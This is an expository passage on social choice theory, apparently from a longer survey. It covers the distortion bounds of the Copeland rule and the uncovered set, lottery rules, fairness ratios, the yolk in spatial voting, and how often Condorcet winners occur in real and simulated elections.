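A lottery can lower the median figure from five to four. Anshelevich and Postl's lottery, Uncovered Set Min-Cover, elects only uncovered candidates. For each candidate, the rule adds up the probabilities of the candidates it beats, and a linear program finds the lottery that makes the largest of these totals as small as possible.

Some lottery keeps this sum at or below one half for every candidate. If none did, linear programming duality would give another lottery that, for every candidate, has a chance above one half of drawing someone who beats that candidate. If we drew two candidates independently from that lottery, the second would beat the first with a chance above one half, and by symmetry the first would beat the second with a chance above one half. Two candidates cannot beat each other, so these chances cannot add up to more than one, which is a contradiction.

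The limit also holds for covered candidates, who are not in the lottery. For each one, some uncovered candidate covers it and beats everyone it beats, so the covered candidate's sum cannot be larger than the uncovered candidate's.

Let X be the candidate with the lowest median cost. With probability at most 1/2, the lottery draws a candidate that loses to X, and that candidate's median cost is at most five times X's. Otherwise it draws X or a candidate that beats X, and the median cost is at most three times X's. The expected median cost is therefore at most (5 + 3)/2 = 4 times X's.

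In the five-candidate election where W is the only Copeland winner, the program gives W a probability of 3/8, X 1/4, and Y1, Y2 and Y3 1/8 each. No candidate beats rivals whose probabilities total more than 3/8, and the lottery's average median cost is at most 3.5 times the lowest median cost of any candidate.

The proof uses only two properties of the lottery, and the randomised Condorcet winner has both. In a tournament it draws only uncovered candidates, and no candidate has more than a one-half probability of beating the one drawn. It therefore guarantees a factor of four for the median as well as the total. Conversely, Uncovered Set Min-Cover guarantees a factor of four for the total, because the path from the candidate it draws to any rival has at most one and a half steps on average.

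Anshelevich and Postl prove that no lottery can guarantee less than three for the median cost. In their example, all voters but one prefer W to X. A lottery that gives X any chance has no guarantee, because everyone else may be at W, which would make W's median cost zero. So W must win for certain. But the same preferences are possible if half the voters are midway between W and X, the lone supporter of X is at distance ½ from X and 3/2 from W, and everyone else is far away. The median cost is then ½ for X and 3/2 for W. Electing a randomly drawn voter's favourite guarantees three for the total cost but has no guarantee for the median, because it gives X a chance of winning.

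### Fairness to the worst-off voters

The sum and the maximum of the voters' costs are the two ends of a scale. For any number k, we can add up the costs of the k voters farthest from a candidate. With k = 1 this is the cost of the worst-off voter, and with k equal to the number of voters it is the total cost.

Goel and colleagues define a winner's fairness ratio by dividing this sum by the lowest sum any candidate achieves for the same k, then taking the largest ratio over all k. A fairness ratio of five is a stronger guarantee than a distortion of five because the same winner must meet the bound for every k, even though the best candidate may differ from one k to another.

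Every uncovered candidate meets it. The proof pairs voters in the same way as the bound for paths of any length. Write T(X) for the sum of the k largest distances to X, and suppose that W weakly beats Y. Pair the voters who disagree about W and Y, and let everyone who is left over be their own partner. For every voter v with partner v′, it follows that

d(v, W) ≤ d(v, X) + d(v′, X) + d(v′, Y).

If v′ prefers W to Y, we go from v to W by way of X and v′ and then replace d(v′, W) with d(v′, Y). If v prefers W to Y, we first replace d(v, W) with d(v, Y) and then go from v to Y by way of X and v′.

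We sum over the k voters farthest from W. Their distances to X add up to at most T(X), the largest sum any k voters can produce, and so do those of their k partners. The partners' distances to Y add up to at most T(Y), so T(W) ≤ 2T(X) + T(Y). If W weakly beats X directly, we can take Y to be X, which gives T(W) ≤ 3T(X). On a path of two steps, the same argument gives T(Y) ≤ 3T(X), so T(W) ≤ 5T(X).

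This argument does not depend on the value of k. The earlier proof with four groups of voters does not extend in this way, because it depends on each group's share of the whole electorate.

A bound on the fairness ratio also covers many measures that penalise unequal distances. For example, if we square each voter's distance before adding, the winner's sum is at most 25 times the lowest, because the square root of that sum is at most five times as large. Goel and colleagues prove a similar result for every convex measure that treats voters alike and does not fall when a voter's distance rises.

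This extension does not hold for lotteries. Electing a random voter's favourite has a fairness ratio of three on average, but it can do much worse when we measure welfare by the square of the total cost. Suppose 99 voters are at one candidate and one voter is at another, one unit away. The squared total cost is 1 for the first candidate and 99² = 9,801 for the second. The lottery elects the second candidate one time in a hundred, so its average squared cost is 99, compared with 1 for always electing the first.

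### The centre of the electorate

In spatial models of politics, any point can be a candidate, since a legislature can usually amend a bill by any amount. Suppose the points form a plane with one dimension for each of two issues, the number of voters is odd, and each voter prefers whichever of two points is closer in a straight line to their ideal point.

A median line is a line with at most half the voters strictly on either side. If all median lines pass through one point, that point is the Condorcet winner. This requires voters to balance each other almost perfectly. Otherwise, as Miller (2014) recounts in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, the top cycle is the entire plane, including points far from all the voters.

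The yolk is the smallest circle that meets every median line, and its radius r measures how far the voters are from perfect balance. McKelvey (1986) showed in *Covering, Dominance, and Institution Free Properties of Social Change* that the uncovered set lies within 4r of the yolk's centre. He also argued that two-candidate electoral competition, cooperation in small committees and strategic voting in legislatures all lead to outcomes in the uncovered set.

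We can check the radius in two steps. Let c be the centre of the yolk. The first step shows that a point x beats every point z that is more than 2r farther from c than x is. Let d and e be the distances of x and z from c. The line midway between x and z separates the voters who prefer x from those who prefer z. Its distance from c is (e² − d²) divided by twice the distance between x and z. Since x and z are at most d + e apart, the line is at least (e − d)/2 from c, which is more than r, so the whole yolk is on x's side of the line. Every median line meets the yolk, so the median line parallel to the midway line is also on x's side. More than half the voters are on that median line or on the side of it away from z, and they all prefer x.

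For the second step, take any point z more than 4r from c. By the first step, c beats z. If z beats some point u, then u is at most 2r closer to c than z is, since otherwise u would beat z. So u is more than 2r from c, and c beats u too. Hence c covers z.

In *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games*, Feld, Grofman and colleagues (1987) reduced the radius to 3.7r by computer calculation, using a covering point 0.4r from the centre on the opposite side. They also proved that the centre of the yolk is uncovered.

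The result is informative only when the yolk is small compared with the spread of the voters. With three voters at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the yolk has its centre at about (0.29, 0.29) and a radius of 0.29. The circle of radius 4r extends 1.17 from the centre, so it contains all three voters, the farthest of whom is 0.77 away. Pareto optimality gives a tighter bound, since it confines the uncovered set to the triangle with the voters at its corners. If the triangle is equilateral, Feld and colleagues show that every point in it is uncovered.

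With many voters the yolk tends to be small. Hu and Bailey (2024), in *On the Approximability of the Yolk in the Spatial Model of Voting*, cite a proof that, under the usual models of where voters are, its radius shrinks to zero as the number of randomly placed voters grows. They also warn against McKelvey's shortcut for computing the yolk, which considers only median lines through at least two voters. With an odd number of voters in a plane, the shortcut can underestimate the radius by a factor of almost two and put the centre far from its true position. With an even number, or in three or more dimensions, the error in the radius has no limit. If the yolk's radius is underestimated, a circle with four times that radius need not contain the uncovered set.

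An uncovered winner lies within 4r of the centre c, so by the triangle inequality no voter is more than 4r farther from the winner than from c. This argument requires c to be available as a candidate, a condition that Feld, Grofman and Miller state in *Centripetal forces in spatial voting*. If only three candidates stand and all are far from the centre, the winner is far from it too.

### Utilities instead of distances

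Suppose each voter divides one unit of utility among the candidates, and the best candidate is the one with the most total utility. Three equal groups of voters rank A, B and C first, respectively, and every voter ranks W second. W beats each of the others by two to one, so W is the Condorcet winner and the only uncovered candidate. But if each voter gives the whole unit to their favourite, A, B and C each have a third of the total utility and W has none.

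Every rule that respects Condorcet winners therefore has unbounded distortion under this measure, including every rule that chooses from the uncovered set. Rules outside this family can do better, but *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (2023) reports that with m candidates every deterministic rule has distortion at least of order m², and that counting first places achieves this order. When first places are counted, at least 1/m of the voters rank the winner first, and each of them gives it at least 1/m of a unit. No candidate can receive more than one unit per voter, so the distortion is at most m², or 100 with ten candidates.

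When costs are distances, we can change any deterministic rule so that it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and its worst-case distortion will not rise, as *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* points out. But with normalised utilities, the same change can turn a finite distortion into an infinite one. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) warns that anyone who picks a rule for its metric guarantee should be confident that costs behave like distances.

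The example with W, however, does not violate the metric assumption. Count a voter's cost for a candidate as one minus the utility, so that each voter has a cost of 0 for the favourite and 1 for everybody else. Goel and colleagues show that costs can come from distances whenever they satisfy

d(v, a) ≤ d(v, b) + d(v′, b) + d(v′, a)

for all voters v and v′ and all candidates a and b. Costs of this kind always do. Voter v′ has only one unit to divide between a and b, so the last two terms add up to at least 1, and no cost exceeds 1. The guarantees for distances therefore apply to the utility that voters miss out on. In the example, the total cost is 1 per voter for W and 2/3 for A, a ratio of 1.5.

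If the best candidate pleases a third of the electorate, electing one who pleases nobody increases total losses by only half. The same utilities therefore give a ratio of 1.5 when we compare losses and an infinite ratio when we compare benefits. Limiting losses to five times the minimum guarantees little when even the best candidate leaves most voters with most of their unit of utility unfulfilled.

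### The case for and against distances

When costs are not distances, majority rule can choose a far costlier option even when there are only two. Suppose a town of 100 residents votes on two routes for a road, W and X. Route W would save 51 residents a minute a day and destroy the homes of the other 49. The 51 have a cost of 1 for W and 1.1 for X, and the 49 have a cost of 100 for W and 0 for X. W wins, although its total cost is about 88 times that of X. These costs cannot be distances. If a voter is at distance 1 from W and 1.1 from X, then W and X are at most 2.1 apart, so no voter's distances to the two could differ by 100.

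The assumption thus excludes the case that most worries critics of majority rule. Anshelevich and colleagues defend it by noting that a voter's cost may reflect the number of issues on which the voter and the candidate disagree, and that political scientists have long used spatial models. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) gives the practical reason that normalised values can be almost arbitrary, while distances allow small constant guarantees. This is a good reason to study the model, but it isn't evidence that voters fit it.

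Even when distances are the right model, always electing Condorcet winners can weaken the welfare guarantee. *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* shows that, even if every voter is exactly at the position of their favourite, a deterministic rule that always elects Condorcet winners has a distortion of at least 3 − 12/(m + 2) with m candidates, or 2.88 with 100. The paper's own rule, which sometimes passes over a Condorcet winner, has a lower distortion for such voters.

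Another objection is that costs may not be comparable across people. If we multiplied one voter's costs by ten, that voter's ranking would stay the same, but the total would change and the triangle inequality might fail. Goel and colleagues assume such comparisons are valid, and median costs and sums over the worst-off voters require them too. Giving everyone one unit of utility also compares voters, since it assumes that a voter who likes one candidate and a voter who likes five have the same amount at stake. Someone who rejects such comparisons can still rely on Pareto optimality and the result about the yolk, which use only each voter's own ranking.

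Some recent work drops distances and instead makes assumptions about how voters turn their utilities into rankings. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) does this for the Copeland rule. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and voters make random errors, so a voter's choice between two candidates gets closer to a coin toss as the difference in their utilities shrinks. The parameter β measures how reliable voters are. In a large electorate, the distortion of the Copeland rule is at most β(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β), whatever the number of candidates. The bound is about 2.6 when β is 2 and about 10 when β is 10.

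The example with W cannot arise in a large electorate of this kind, because voters who get nothing from either W or A would split evenly between them, and A would win with the help of its own supporters. But the bound grows without limit as voters become more reliable, so the guarantee depends on voters making mistakes.

*Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* assumes instead that voters care about each other. Each voter ranks the candidates by a weighted average of their own utility and the average utility of the whole electorate, with weight γ on the latter. Suppose that half the voters rank W above Y. Adding up their comparisons shows that the total utility of Y is at most 2/γ − 1 times that of W. For a path of two steps, this factor is squared. When γ is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, the factor is √5 for one step and five for two. If γ is at least this large, the two-step principle gives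 the same guarantee as before without using distances.

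## How the rules do in ordinary and random elections

The Copeland rule's loss comes close to five only in elections with a majority cycle, two nearly tied votes and voters in very specific positions. Few real elections have a majority cycle.

### How often there is a Condorcet winner

When an election has a Condorcet winner, the Copeland and Slater rules both elect them, which keeps the distortion below three. If that candidate gets at least 60% of the votes against every rival, the one-step bound falls to 2.33.

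Political elections nearly always have a Condorcet winner. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) found one in all but two of 538 American ranked-choice elections and in every Scottish council election they examined. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) covers 1,171 ranked-choice elections, 13 of which had no Condorcet winner.

Most countries do not collect rankings, so *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* relies on surveys in which voters rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. Among its 253 elections, only Peru's 2011 presidential election showed a cycle, and weighting the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters removed it. The authors also redrew each sample 10,000 times to see how much the results depended on chance. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, none of the redrawn samples contained a cycle.

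The same paper cites a study of 196 parliamentary elections. Most of the elections had no party that strictly beat all the others, but each had at least one that lost to none of them. The bound of three also applies to such a party.

Condorcet winners appear less consistently outside politics. Todd and Volić found one in 73.62% of 22,309 internet polls, many of them presumably small. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* cites figures from another polling site, where 83% of non-political polls with at least 10 votes had one, as did 98.8% of those with at least 300. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), whose varied data include Formula 1 races and the Tour de France, reports a Condorcet winner in 86% of elections overall but in only 37% of those based on rankings of cities.

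*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) reports that in simulations of a spatial model with 15 voters, the chance of a Condorcet winner fell from 98% with three candidates to 59% with fifty.

### Simulated elections

Frank and Lederer measured distortion on ballots that nobody had designed to be difficult. They compared five rules, all of which use chance:

| Rule | Worst case |
|---|---|
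| A randomly drawn voter's favourite | 3 |
| Randomised Condorcet winner (sees only majority results) | 4 |
| Maximal lottery (sees margins) | 3 |
| Plurality-Veto, with a random choice among those who win under some order of voters | 3 |
| The combined rule of Charikar and colleagues | 2.753 |

The Copeland and Slater rules are not included here. The most similar rule that is included is the randomised Condorcet winner, which also elects only uncovered candidates when no two candidates tie head-to-head.

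The artificial elections came from 14 settings of five models. In the simplest model, every ranking is equally likely. Two others place voters and candidates at random in a cube or a ball with up to 15 dimensions. Another gives voters noisy copies of one shared ranking. In the last, the urn model, each ranking that a voter receives becomes more likely for later voters. For every setting, Frank and Lederer generated 1,000 elections with each combination of 5, 10 or 15 candidates and 11, 21, and so on up to 201 voters, for a total of 840,000.

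Frank and Lederer then computed the worst case for each election. Even when the ballots came from points in a cube, they used only the rankings and searched for the distances that made the rule perform worst. They solved a linear program like Kempe's for each candidate in turn and took the largest result as the distortion. For 201 voters and 15 candidates, writing out every triangle inequality would take on the order of ten million constraints. They needed only about 45,000 by building on biased metrics, in which one number per candidate determines all the distances. Their program takes about 20 seconds for an election of that size.

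The averages mostly lay between 2 and 2.5. The randomised Condorcet winner and the maximal lottery performed almost identically, although their worst cases are four and three respectively. The combined rule usually did best, with averages between 2 and 2.15. The newer lottery in *Draw, Then Draw* (2026) guarantees about the same in every election.

An average of 2.2 means that the ballots typically cannot rule out a winner with 2.2 times the social cost of the best candidate. The actual ratio can be no higher than this and may be lower.

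The results for two of the models are less reassuring. When all voters and candidates lie on a line, a Condorcet winner always exists and both Condorcet lotteries elect it. With five candidates, their average was still high, and some elections came close to three, probably because the winner often beats a neighbouring candidate by very little. In the urn model, a few rankings can dominate the ballots, and each rule came close to its own worst case in at least one election. Large blocs of identical ballots may therefore be a sign that a rule will do badly.

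Frank and Lederer also tested the rules on real data, using the *Spotify Daily* dataset from PrefLib, an online library of preference data. Each day of 2017 is an election in which countries rank songs by number of plays. They trimmed the data so that every remaining country ranked every remaining song, which left a typical election with 40 to 50 voters and about 20 candidates. In the first three months, one song was often so dominant that every rule except picking a random voter's favourite had very low distortion. After that, distortion was similar to that in the artificial electorates. Countries ranking songs are very different from citizens choosing a government, so these results show at best that the artificial ballots are not wildly unrealistic.

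### When every ranking is equally likely

For the simplest model, Frank and Lederer proved that with m candidates, the expected distortion of every rule with finite worst-case distortion settles between 2 and 2 + 1/(m − 1) as the number of voters grows. Every such rule that elects a single candidate without using chance approaches the top of that range, which is 2.5 for three candidates, 2.25 for five and 2.07 for fifteen. This includes the Copeland rule, the Slater rule and any other rule that always elects a candidate from the top cycle.

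The ratio 2 + 1/(m − 1) comes from an electorate in which all rankings of the m candidates are equally common. Let W be whichever candidate wins and X any other candidate. The voters who rank X first, a share 1/m, are located at X and are one unit from every other candidate. All other voters are at distance ½ from X and from the candidates they rank above X, and at distance 3/2 from those they rank below X. The average distance to X is therefore ½(1 − 1/m). Half the voters rank X above W, and each of them is one unit farther from W than from X. The other half are equally far from both, so the average distance to W is larger by ½. The ratio of the average distance to W to the average distance to X is 1 + m/(m − 1), which equals 2 + 1/(m − 1).

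This holds for every choice of W, because the candidates are interchangeable. A lottery does better by giving X some chance of winning, and giving every candidate an equal chance lowers the figure to exactly 2. Choosing a random voter's favourite approaches that equal lottery as the electorate grows, so the crudest of the five rules is the best here. It was usually the worst in the more structured models, which have good compromise candidates.

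### When voters make mistakes

So far, voters have always ranked the closer of two candidates higher, even when the difference is slight. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Goyal and Sarmasarkar, 2024) allows for voter errors. In its main example, a voter who is r times as far from B as from A ranks A above B with probability r^θ/(1 + r^θ), where a larger θ means more reliable voters. If θ is 2, a voter twice as far from B as from A ranks them correctly 80% of the time. Social cost still depends on the true distances.

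When voters make errors, the worst case for a single majority win is less severe. The usual example puts half the voters at X and half midway between X and W, but voters who err are equally likely to choose either candidate at the midpoint, so W would get only a quarter of the votes. To win, W needs supporters who are closer to it and therefore farther from X. For θ = 2, the worst arrangement puts 58.6% of the voters 0.707 of the way from X to W and the rest at X. The first group chooses W 85.4% of the time, which gives W half the votes. W's social cost is then only 1.41 times X's.

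A Copeland winner needs at most two such steps, so in a large electorate its distortion is at most the square of the one-step figure:

| θ | One step | Two steps, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.46 | 2.13 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.84 | 3.39 |
| no errors (limit) | 3 | 9 |

Squaring gives a loose bound, as the last row shows, since the true figure without errors is five. Goyal and Sarmasarkar therefore put both votes into one optimisation problem with three groups of voters. Its solution bounds the loss over two steps, and elections with three candidates can come arbitrarily close to that bound. But there is no formula for the solution yet, and they leave open how to recover the figure of five in the limit.

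Errors also change which rules do well. For θ = 2, electing a random voter's favourite has a distortion of at least 1 + √(m − 1)/2, or 6 with 101 candidates, because a voter near X may still name one of the other 100. The distortion of Plurality-Veto also grows with the number of candidates. The weighted uncovered set keeps a constant bound but loses its advantage over the Copeland rule, because it can admit a candidate W with 38.2% of the votes against X. If 44.7% of the voters are at the 0.707 point, W gets that share and has a social cost 2.16 times that of X, already above the Copeland rule's limit of 2.

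All this depends on voters erring independently of one another. A false rumour that misleads everyone in the same direction is outside the model.

### How much the uncovered set narrows the field

When there is no Condorcet winner, the uncovered set may exclude few or no candidates. In *Choosing from a Large Tournament*, Fey proves that if a fair coin decides each pairwise contest, the probability that every candidate is uncovered approaches one as the number of candidates grows.

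In a random election with n candidates, covering quickly becomes rare as n grows. For y to cover x, y must beat x, which has probability ½, and no third candidate may lose to x and beat y. Each third candidate does this with probability ¼, so none does with probability (3/4)^(n − 2). The expected number of pairs in which one candidate covers the other is therefore n(n − 1)/2 × (3/4)^(n − 2), which is about 1 for 20 candidates and 0.0012 for 50.

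Deciding each pairwise contest by a coin toss gives the weaker candidate an unrealistically good chance. *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* examines how rare upsets must be before the uncovered set excludes anyone. Suppose each candidate beats any other with probability at least p. For any two candidates x and y, a third candidate loses to x and beats y with probability at least p², so on average at least about np² candidates do both. Once this number exceeds 2 log n, using natural logarithms, every pair in a large tournament almost certainly has such a third candidate, and the uncovered set contains everyone. The threshold for p is √(2 log n/n), about 30% for 100 candidates and 12% for 1,000.

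Suppose n candidates can be ranked by strength so that each weaker candidate beats each stronger one with probability below 0.6√(log n/n), which is about 13% for 100 candidates and 5% for 1,000. Then the uncovered set almost surely excludes at least one candidate as n grows. It may still contain all the others, so this result doesn't guarantee a shortlist.

Some narrower methods help more than others. Fey's theorem also covers the Banks set, and *The Minimal Covering Set in Large Tournaments* extends it to Dutta's set. The bipartisan set is more selective, containing half the candidates on average in a random tournament. Its size is always odd, and in a random tournament it equals any odd number k with probability C(n, k)/2^(n − 1), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k candidates from n. With five candidates, its size is one with probability 5/16, three with probability 10/16 and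 five with probability 1/16.

The Copeland rule usually selects far fewer candidates than the uncovered set does, but its winners lead by a small margin. In a random tournament with 101 candidates, the average number of wins is 50 and most candidates have between 40 and 60. Fey notes that as the number of candidates grows, the leader's advantage over the runner-up becomes negligible relative to that number, and he is not persuaded that the leader is significantly better. His theorem also somewhat weakens Moulin's objection that a Copeland winner can lie outside the top cycle of the uncovered set, because that cycle contains every candidate in nearly all large random tournaments.

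Independent coin tosses are a poor model of the majority comparisons between candidates. With seven candidates, coin tosses produce a Condorcet winner 11% of the time. If each voter instead ranks the candidates at random, the figure is at least 63%, according to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, because majority comparisons based on rankings tend to be consistent with each other. Any shared leaning among voters makes upsets rarer still, since a majority vote amplifies it. *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* extends its theorem to a fixed number of voters who compare each pair with independent errors, but with 21 voters the theorem's condition requires at least about 200 billion candidates. The same paper cites experiments with more realistic ballots, in which most methods excluded many more candidates than the theorems for coin tosses suggest.

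### A guarantee that everyone shares

If all fifty candidates are uncovered, the social cost of each is at most five times that of any other. This guarantee doesn't help voters choose among them, since a candidate picked at random also meets it. In a large random tournament, a random pick has an even better bound on average. About half the candidates beat any given candidate X and the rest reach X in two steps, so the average path is about one and a half steps and the average social cost is at most close to four times that of X.

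When no candidate is covered, how much the choice of winner matters depends on why. If the voters' rankings are random, the candidates are much alike, and every winner has a distortion near two. But the five-candidate election in which W faces X and the three Y candidates also has no covered candidate, and there W's social cost is 4.92 times that of X.
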